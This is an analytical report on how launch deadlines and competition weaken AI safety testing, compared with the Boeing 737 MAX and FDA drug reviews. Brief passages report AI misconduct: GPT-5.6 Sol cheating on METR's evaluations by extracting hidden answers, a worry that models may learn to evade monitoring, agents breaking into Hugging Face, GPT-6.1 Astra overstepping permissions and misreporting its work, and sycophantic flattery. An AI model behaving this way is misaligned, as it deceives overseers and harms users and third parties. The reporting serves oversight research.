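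OpenAI also delayed the launch of GPT-6 Astra to test it for longer, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

### Which version the testers saw

If the launch date is fixed and training runs late, testers can start on time only by using a checkpoint, a saved version of a model that is still in training. The people who spoke to the Financial Times said OpenAI did this. A former technical employee called it bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. An outsider cannot check that claim without results from both versions. A careful developer could do most of the testing on a checkpoint and then repeat the most important tests on the final model, which would take far less time than starting again.

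A model may also keep changing after its launch. Kahn and colleagues report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pushed to release o1 in September 2024 mainly to impress investors in a funding round of up to $7 billion. Nearly three weeks after the launch, the team that makes models safer and more helpful, usually before release, was still refining o1. Some staff had considered it unsafe to release, but two members of the board's safety committee said the release had "demonstrated rigorous evaluations and safety mitigations".

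In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that developers file a hash of each checkpoint with an auditor, which would make it easy to prove which version was tested. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights, and it changes if any of them change. After filing the hash, the company could use the model internally only for safety testing for a fixed period, initially 10 days and possibly rising to 90.

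The proposal is about internal use, but the same filing would let an auditor confirm after a release that the company shipped the weights it had tested. It would also record when the waiting period began. The hash would not cover filters and monitoring, which are not part of the weights. For a product like Claude Opus 5.5, whose certificate relies heavily on such safeguards, the developer would need to record the versions of those safeguards separately.

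### Late and missing reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release and that the card was "forthcoming". Google still had not published it a week later, but did so later that month. Fortune also noted that OpenAI had released Deep Research, a model that carries out research tasks online, weeks before its system card. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-4o in August 2024, almost three months after the model's launch.

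OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, according to *Lab Behavior & Industry*, a web page that tracks AI companies' safety practices. The company said the model was not at the frontier. Requiring full reports only for frontier models is reasonable, but it lets developers decide which of their models count. xAI launched Grok 4 as a frontier model on 9 July 2025, but its model card is dated 20 August, six weeks later.

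A late model card does not prove late testing. Google said it had done the tests, and writing up hundreds of results takes staff time that a launch also needs. But until the card is published, customers have only the company's word. Staff who write the card after launch also know how the launch went, which may affect how they describe a borderline result.

OpenAI has since published its main cards on time. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is dated 9 July, the day the models became generally available, and it published the *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra on the day of that model's release. According to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Google now reports separate assessments of content safety and advanced capabilities in its documentation for Gemini models. A gap like the ones in 2025 could now also breach California's rule on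 transparency reports.

Readers now have to check whether a card has changed since release. OpenAI added test results to the GPT-5.6 card on 3 August. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's card that covers "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. The updates are useful, and both cards date them. Anyone who cites a card as evidence of what OpenAI knew at release should leave out later additions.

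### Outside evaluators in 2026

Outside evaluators face the same pressure with fewer resources than the developer. Some of them told Axios in July 2026 that they had much less time with models before release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Researchers often share one connection to the model with other testers, and the developer caps the number of requests.

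Suppose that three evaluators share a connection with a limit of 3,000 requests a day, and each gets a third of it for ten days. Each can send 10,000 requests. If one run of a long agent task takes 200 requests, that is enough for 50 runs, and 50 clean runs cannot rule out a failure rate of nearly 6%. More days or a higher cap would help equally. OpenAI, by comparison, spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards. (It counted in A100 equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip.)

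Good tests have also become expensive. Chris Canal, head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a well-known cybersecurity benchmark, in which models must exploit serious unpublished vulnerabilities. To build it responsibly, his company would have to buy information about such vulnerabilities at $50,000 to $100,000 each. He says the Russian and North Korean governments bid up prices in that market.

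Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says evaluators get short windows and limited access because companies let them in voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. An evaluator who complains about having three days may get no access next time, so public complaints probably understate the problem. The access times evaluators publish vary widely. METR had access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in 2025, compared with ten business days for Claude Opus 5.5 in 2026. These figures can't establish a trend because the developers and the kinds of test were different.

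Good access doesn't guarantee a usable result either. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR treated the cheating:

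- about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure;
- 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours;
- more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, relying on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. The conclusion is plausible, but its reliance on OpenAI's scores makes it less independent than it sounds.

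METR's contract also limited what it could publish. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, so METR advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

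METR found the model's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because OpenAI had detected it and shared the incidents. METR would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to evade monitoring. It argues that ruling this out would take deep access to the company's internal systems, which a test shortly before release can't provide.

OpenAI agreed to longer assessments in November. Apollo Research will have a team of six working inside the company for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Critics still consider the access too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers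 worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The first assessments focus on training and internal use. They may produce much better evidence about how OpenAI works, but they don't give anyone more time to test a particular model before its launch.

### How to rebuild a test timeline

An outsider who suspects that a launch date cut the tests short can put the public documents in order.

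1. List every release date. Vetted partners, paying customers and the general public may get a model on different days.
2. Find the earliest sign of the planned launch date, such as an event invitation or a leaked schedule, and compare it with the dates of the tests.
3. For each result, note which model the testers used. It may be the final version or an earlier one, with its safeguards or without them.
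4. For each outside evaluator, look for the first and last days of access. If only the publication date is available, treat it as the latest day on which the reported tests could have ended.
5. Compare the date of the system card with the first release, and mark any results that the developer added later.
6. Add what was happening around the company in the same weeks, including rivals' launches, funding rounds and government demands.
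7. Label each entry as a dated document, a named person's statement, an anonymous claim or an inference. Then ask the developer about the gaps.

GPT-5.6 is a good test case because several organisations left dated records. OpenAI says in its launch post that it worked with expert organisations and trusted partners to test and strengthen the safeguards during a preview before general availability. Callahan, in *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway*, dates the government's clearance to 26 June and the public release to 9 July. The Information's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* attributes the government's request to security concerns.

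| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | The US government forces Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models | Lee's press account |
| June | The administration asks OpenAI to stagger a release | The Information; that the model was GPT-5.6 is an inference |
| By 26 June | METR tests the final checkpoint of Sol | METR, in a report of that date |
| 26 June | The government clears the model | Callahan; Lee has it still waiting at the end of the month |
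| Before 9 July | OpenAI and its partners test and strengthen the safeguards during a preview | OpenAI |
| 9 July | General release and system card | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face during internal tests that include Sol | OpenAI's incident report |
| 3 August | OpenAI adds new test results to the system card | OpenAI |

The table shows that METR had the final checkpoint of Sol at least 13 days before general release, which answers the 2025 complaint about testing unfinished versions, at least for METR's work. That answer does not extend to the safeguards, because OpenAI was still strengthening them during the preview. The results added on 3 August come from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material that a model reads. OpenAI published these results 25 days after the release, so they cannot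 count as public support for the original certificate, though OpenAI may have had some of them earlier.

The other entries are harder to interpret. The thirteen days between METR's report and general release might reflect extra caution by OpenAI, or the company might have been waiting because the government had asked for a staggered launch. METR's summary gives no start date for its access, so readers can't tell from it whether the evaluation took three days or three weeks. The length of OpenAI's own search is also unclear, because 700,000 GPU hours could mean two weeks on about 2,100 chips or one day on about 29,000.

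In the system card, OpenAI wrote that Sol could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets in its cybersecurity tests. Two days after publication, OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face. The attack is a good reason to ask how hard the testers had tried to elicit Sol's abilities before 9 July, and how OpenAI defined a hardened target. It does not prove the card wrong, because a more capable research model took part and OpenAI had disabled some safeguards for the test.

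A timeline can disprove a specific statement, such as a developer's claim to have tested the final model when the last test ended before that model existed. But testing can be poor even when the timeline has no gaps, and a team that prepared for weeks can test well in a short window. Outsiders also can't infer motives from the dates. In May 2024 an outsider could have seen that OpenAI had launched GPT-4o the day before Google's conference and without a system card. The nine days, the request for more time and the fallback plan became public only because people inside the company talked to reporters.

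## Where pressure changes the rules or the sign-off

A developer can finish every test on time and still issue a weak certificate, because it can lower the standard the results have to meet or the person who signs can set a warning aside. Test dates won't show either problem, so an outsider has to compare successive versions of the company's rules and find out who objected to a release and who overruled them.

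### A model of a safety race

Rivalry can lower standards even when every company fears a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how, using a small mathematical model in which n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.

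The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now slightly more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, at

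s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if μ is at least en. This is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, each chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Nobody wanted either result. If the two teams halve their enmity, both choose full safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability, or everybody's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

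| Teams and enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

"Racing to the Precipice" reports a surprising result, that information makes the race more dangerous. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams, so it takes more risk when a rival is close.

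The model has one finish line and one winner, whereas real developers release a series of AI systems and share the market. It also leaves out regulators, customers who leave after an accident, and binding agreements, all of which would make skimping on safety less attractive. But it assumes that a team suffers fully from any disaster it causes. A real company bears only part of the harm when a customer uses its AI for an attack, so it has less reason to be careful. Nobody has measured e or μ for the AI industry, so the percentages are not estimates of real risk. The model does show that standards can fall even when no company is reckless or wants a disaster.

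### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires for a dangerous ability if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

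OpenAI's reason is that a badly protected rival model raises the risk for everyone, which limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. If criminals can already get help from the rival, stricter filters at OpenAI mostly inconvenience honest users. This argument is reasonable for one model at one moment but less convincing over time, because the rival might fix its filters a month later, leaving OpenAI's model easier to misuse.

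The clause also lets the least careful developer influence the standard. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99% of requests for help with a weapon and a rival's stop 60%. OpenAI could drop to 70% and still be more protective than the rival, and only its own judgement about overall risk would prevent such a drop.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when the framework came out. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a more general criticism. It praises the new text's clearer structure but concludes that the text "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards do not specify how sure OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work. Without a fixed level of assurance, outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI has lowered its requirements.

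OpenAI may also find its own condition hard to meet, because it can hardly confirm rigorously that its rivals' safeguards are worse without knowing what standards they follow. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, the company wrote that it increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards.

OpenAI could reach the same result without invoking the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose, so a rival's release could make OpenAI's safeguards look sufficient. The framework does not require a public announcement when the group considers that risk.

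### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge to pause

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the promise in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

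Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME magazine that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors kept moving forward. The company offered more disclosure in return, including its periodic risk reports. Chris Painter of METR told the magazine he worried that, without a fixed limit, danger could rise in small steps, none of which would set off an alarm.

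Under Anthropic's new rule, how careful the company promises to be depends on how far ahead it is. This closely resembles the behaviour Armstrong and colleagues predict for a team that knows its rivals' abilities. Anthropic could reply that it is being honest about a constraint any company would face, and withdrawing a promise openly is certainly better than breaking it. But Anthropic has removed the old pledge for close races, where it mattered most because a company then has the strongest reason to continue.

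Anthropic did slow down later that year, though no rule forced it to. Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, announced in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that pretraining of its next model would be delayed by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Amodei wrote that the company wanted better alignment and security against theft of the model's weights. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

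Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a blog critical of the AI companies, objects that outsiders never saw the original start date and will not see the new one. The blogger still believes that Anthropic moved something, because its prospectus had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" and a false statement there carries legal risk. Both points are fair. The prospectus makes it likely that the delay was real, but only Anthropic decides when it has done enough to resume.

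Others consider the delay too short. Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that developers should pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. The group thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. The disagreement is mainly about how hard it is to make very capable AI safe, which a six-week delay cannot settle.

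### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they were angry or had a harmful plan. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and in May published an account of its mistake, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

In tests before release, the update did well on automated evaluations, and users seemed to like it in A/B tests, which compare two versions on real users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so it had to choose between the good test results and a concern it had not measured. It launched the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

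Commercial interest could have affected OpenAI's decision through the choice of evidence, although OpenAI does not blame a rival or a deadline in its account. User approval is valuable to a company that sells subscriptions, but it is a poor test for flattery because people often enjoy being flattered. OpenAI had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it concluded that this may have made the flattery worse. The same user preferences affected both the model's training and the test of whether it was ready.

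OpenAI afterwards promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative. This is useful because experts often notice a new kind of failure before anyone has designed a test for it. The case also suggests that a safety process needs more than better measurements, because OpenAI had a correct warning but gave more weight to the numbers.

### Testimony about OpenAI's safety board

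Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in California in spring 2026. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's preparations for highly capable AI, testified that Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, had made a version of GPT-4 available in India through Bing before an older review body, the Deployment Safety Board, had reviewed it. She did not consider that model very dangerous, but she worried about the precedent, because a company needs people to follow the process reliably before its models become dangerous.

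Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, said in recorded testimony that Sam Altman had falsely told her the legal department had decided another model did not need to go to the board. If her account is right, misdescribing this safety requirement to her was more serious than openly overruling the board would have been, because an executive who thinks no review is required has no reason to ask for one. Her testimony does not establish that an unreviewed model reached the public.

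The trial did not settle whether these accounts were accurate, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*. Two former board members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were among several witnesses who described concerns about Altman's truthfulness. OpenAI dismissed the suit as sour grapes from a competitor, and Musk did own a rival company. His motives are a reason to prefer documents to recollections, especially for events several years old, though they do not make the witnesses wrong.

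The Deployment Safety Board predates OpenAI's current framework, so the testimony is weak evidence about releases in 2026. It matters more for how outsiders read a framework. Each incident concerned whether a model had to go through the process at all, and a company can follow every later step for the models that do while others skip the process.

### Releases that companies held back

Some companies have also accepted a delay because of a warning. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model overstepped its permissions and misreported its work. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in which a model that stops at every obstacle is lazy, while one that always pushes on may do things nobody allowed. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, so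 OpenAI gave up an improvement that customers would probably have noticed.

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of an effective sign-off than any framework, but it only shows what OpenAI does when a safety problem also makes the product worse. An agent that exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. A business customer whose files it changes without permission will complain, and may leave. A model that gives one user in a million useful help with a weapon, however, might please every paying customer. It is harder to find a case in which safety and product quality clearly conflicted.

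Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September that his company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. The delay may have been a careful decision, but mentioning it also helped his argument, and outsiders would need to know what Meta found and changed to judge it.

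Developers have reported the costs of such decisions mostly in words:

| Decision in 2026 | Length | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Claude Mythos | February to June | Amodei: "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" |
| OpenAI stops training and evaluating its most capable models | 11 days, after the incident of 20 September | OpenAI: "a real competitive cost" |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned October release cancelled | No figure; GPT-6 Astra remained available |
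| Meta delays Muse | Not specified in Zuckerberg's remarks as reported | No figure |
| Anthropic delays pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No figure; Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" |

The quotation about Mythos comes from a Tech Trenches report on a post Amodei wrote in October. The length of OpenAI's stoppage comes from the company's November account of its new safety practices. Safeguards can also take a lot of computing even when they cause no delay. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

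thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's claim that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. thezvi's answer is that the company sometimes does the right thing at a cost and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its hand. The timing of its products supports some caution. As Tech Trenches notes, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay calling for a slower pace, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading.

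### The money at stake

In May 2026, the Los Angeles Times put OpenAI's value at $852 billion. OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, were all planning to sell shares to the public. By late September, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November.

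Sales figures for private companies are less certain. Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) relied on unnamed sources. If the figure is about right and a new model would raise revenue by 5%, each week of delay would cost OpenAI about $67 million. The 5% is only an illustration, but even a much smaller gain would exceed California's maximum fine.

Delaying a release costs a company much less than its whole revenue, because customers keep paying for the older model. Companies probably fear more that customers will switch to a rival's product and stay there, or that investors will conclude the company has fallen behind. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Pressure also comes from outside the companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety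 slowdown* estimates that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the press reported its six-week delay. An index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy, and nobody can separate the effect of those purchases from the effect of the news. The rise is therefore weak evidence that investors reward safety, but it weakens the argument that they would have punished a modest delay.

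### Reasons to be careful

A company can gain commercially from a reputation for safety. Amodei says that when new recruits join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Anthropic asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then usually become more interested in the practice. thezvi likes the method but suspects that some candidates give the reason they think Anthropic wants to hear. A company's reputation also depends only on what outsiders can see, such as a published system card, so it gives the company little reason to spend an extra week on a test that nobody will hear about.

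Legal liability can expose more of what happens inside a company, because a court can order it to hand over internal messages. If a listed company tells the market that a model is safe and its shares collapse after a disaster, investors can also sue, claiming that it misled them. The risk of being sued gives executives a reason to be careful about what they put in a certificate. It could also teach staff to keep doubts out of writing, which would leave a poorer record of dissent. And lawsuits deter a company only if it expects to still exist when the case is decided, which a catastrophe might prevent.

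### Who gains from safety rules

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity, merging teams and agreeing on limits. Axios reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have called for something similar in a petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, which urges Washington to support an international framework able to slow AI development. They wrote that no lab can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

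Critics suspect that American AI companies also want a slower pace to limit competition. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites Mozilla's estimate that in September 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were only about four months behind the leading closed American ones. Many of these open-weight models are Chinese and cheaper than their American rivals. Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, calls it "very suspicious timing" that American companies want a slower pace just as these models undercut them. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warns against letting companies form a "safety cartel".

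Of the two critics, Loke says the companies have both safety and commercial worries, and von Thun believes they sincerely hold many of their views. Open-weight models also carry real risks. A rule can therefore be justified even if it profits the company that proposes it, so the company's motive is a reason to have others write the rule rather than reject it.

A leading lab may gain from stressing the dangers of AI in general, or of its rivals' models, if the result is a rule that burdens those rivals. When it certifies its own model, however, it gains from finding the risk low. A chief executive's essay warning frankly about AI is therefore no evidence that the company judged its latest release strictly.

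Tech Trenches gives an example of how to test such a proposal. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days before it uses a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, with exemptions for alignment and security work. A shorter wait is understandable while rivals have none, and it still requires some sacrifice. But Anthropic decides which work is exempt, and for now outsiders have to trust that it does so fairly.

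## Pressure on certifiers in aviation, medicines, auditing and credit rating

No one can measure how much commercial pressure distorts AI developers' certificates, because developers have released too few models and kept too many records private. Aircraft makers, drug regulators, pollution auditors and credit-rating agencies have issued certifications under pressure for much longer, and researchers and investigators have tried to measure the effects. Their evidence ranges from a randomised experiment to a single congressional inquiry.

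### Boeing employees who certified the 737 MAX

On 8 March 2017 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, certified the Boeing 737 MAX, a new version of an airliner that dates from the 1960s. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes a faulty sensor triggered flight software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. The aircraft had two such sensors, but Boeing had designed the software to rely on only one.

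Boeing was under "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with Airbus's new A320neo, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The staff investigated for 18 months, collecting about 600,000 pages of records and holding two dozen official interviews. They found that in 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours of work from the tests that check whether changes to an aircraft's electronics have broken anything. In 2013 managers rejected an engineer's proposal for a backup speed indicator, because of its cost and because it might have required airlines to train pilots in simulators. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, which the head of the programme called an "excitement generator".

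The FAA authorises some of an aircraft manufacturer's employees to judge on its behalf whether designs meet its rules, while the manufacturer continues to pay them. In November 2016, at the height of the certification work, Boeing surveyed more than 520 of these representatives, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Of those who responded, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, most of them (four in five) more than once, and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it. In their comments, employees mentioned workload, schedules and confusion between their two roles.

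Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, replied that 97% of employees in the survey understood how to report undue pressure, and that competition "never, never takes priority over safety". But employees can know how to report pressure and still be afraid to do it. Boeing's chief engineer gave a better answer, that the company trained managers in how to treat the representatives and that the FAA had audited its response to the survey and agreed with it. The survey recorded perceptions at one company at one time, with no comparison group, so it cannot show that the MAX programme was worse than others.

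The committee also documented four instances in which representatives failed to act for the FAA. In 2013 one agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because describing it as new might have required more certification work and pilot training. Four representatives knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator when MCAS activated wrongly, a condition the pilot found "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA. In 2016 another representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, both of which became central to the crashes, but did not tell the FAA.

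Not all of this broke the rules, and both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with them. An aircraft can therefore meet every written requirement and still be unsafe. Delegation was one weakness, but using government employees as certifiers would not have removed the pressure. FAA managers sometimes overruled the agency's own engineers in Boeing's favour, and in a draft internal survey of the agency's safety staff, 49% of respondents believed that safety concerns would not be addressed.

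The inquiry gives much better evidence of what people did than of what would have happened without the pressure. Engineers working without time pressure could also have overestimated how quickly pilots would react. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the MAX factory, asked for a temporary halt to production because exhausted workers were skipping established procedures. By his account, the head of the 737 programme told him that "the military is not a profit-making organization". Boeing kept increasing production. The committee found no evidence that the problems Pierson identified contributed to either crash, so his warning is evidence about Boeing's priorities but not about the cause of the accidents.

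Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but tightened it. The FAA must now approve each representative, managers may not interfere with the representatives' work, and manufacturers must tell the FAA about software that can move the controls without a pilot's command. An expert panel set up under the law reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs.

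The FAA had exempted the MAX from a requirement for a modern system that alerts pilots to faults, partly because of cost. The new law also barred the agency from certifying airliners without such a system after December 2022. Boeing had not finished certifying two further versions of the MAX by then, so Congress lifted the deadline for them on condition that Boeing add other safety features.

AI developers also rely on employees to judge their own company's product, but these employees don't act for a regulator. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, advises the leadership that appoints it. A duty to report bad results to outsiders would transfer well from aviation, since the FAA would have found the ten-second test valuable and needed no special skill to understand it. A developer could also survey its safety staff every year about undue pressure and publish the answers.

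The rest of the aviation system transfers less easily to AI. Aviation regulators have detailed design rules, and a crash is impossible to hide. After two similar 737 MAX crashes, regulators could see that the certificate was wrong and ground the fleet. If an AI model helps someone plan an attack, its developer may never find out. A developer can replace a model on its own servers within hours, whereas the MAX was still grounded after 18 months. But frequent updates also require frequent certification.

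### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Drug review has deadlines for decisions, which aircraft certification did not. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a new medicine. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that in 2008 the FDA's targets were to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or within six months for those with priority. No law required the FDA to meet its targets, but the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. Faster reviews helped patients who needed the drugs, but the question remains whether the deadlines also made the decisions worse.

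Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Approvals bunched in the last weeks before the deadline. In the figures as first published, the odds that a company later withdrew a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the deadline group (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8), and the odds of a later "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high. These estimates are very uncertain because few drugs are ever withdrawn.

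FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data set contained errors and that, after they corrected these, the link with safety problems was not statistically significant. Carpenter and colleagues revised their data and stood by the link. In 2012, a team led by Carpenter again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems afterwards. A replication by a third group would be more useful than another exchange between the two sides, because the critics worked for the agency whose decisions were in question and Carpenter's team was defending its own paper.

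The comparison is observational, so even perfect data would leave other explanations open. The FDA may approve an obviously safe drug early and take until the last week before the deadline over a doubtful one. Drugs approved just before the deadline would then have more problems later, even if the deadline had no effect. However, the comparison group includes drugs approved after their deadlines, which were presumably difficult cases too, and this counts against that explanation. The extra time may have helped reviewers catch problems, although the reviewers chose which drugs got it.

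The remedies have left the deadlines in place. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA more power to demand studies and label changes after a drug is approved, and since 2012 the FDA has started the review period for entirely new drugs two months later. Both changes are sensible responses to rushed decisions, but neither shows whether rushing caused the safety problems.

For AI, the nearest equivalent is government review with a time limit, as in the proposed American AI Security Act, under which a developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. A drug company cannot do so when the FDA is late, so an AI reviewer with unresolved doubts would be less able to delay a decision than an FDA reviewer is.

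The same method could in principle test the effect of developers' own deadlines, by comparing models released just before a rival's launch (GPT-4o, for example) with models released at quieter times. But the FDA approves dozens of new drugs a year, and doctors report side effects to it for decades, while AI developers release far fewer frontier models and replace them within months. A developer can also tighten a filter after launch without announcing that it has corrected a safety mistake, so the public record would lack the outcome that Carpenter and colleagues counted. The incident reports that California and New York require could eventually supply some of the missing data.

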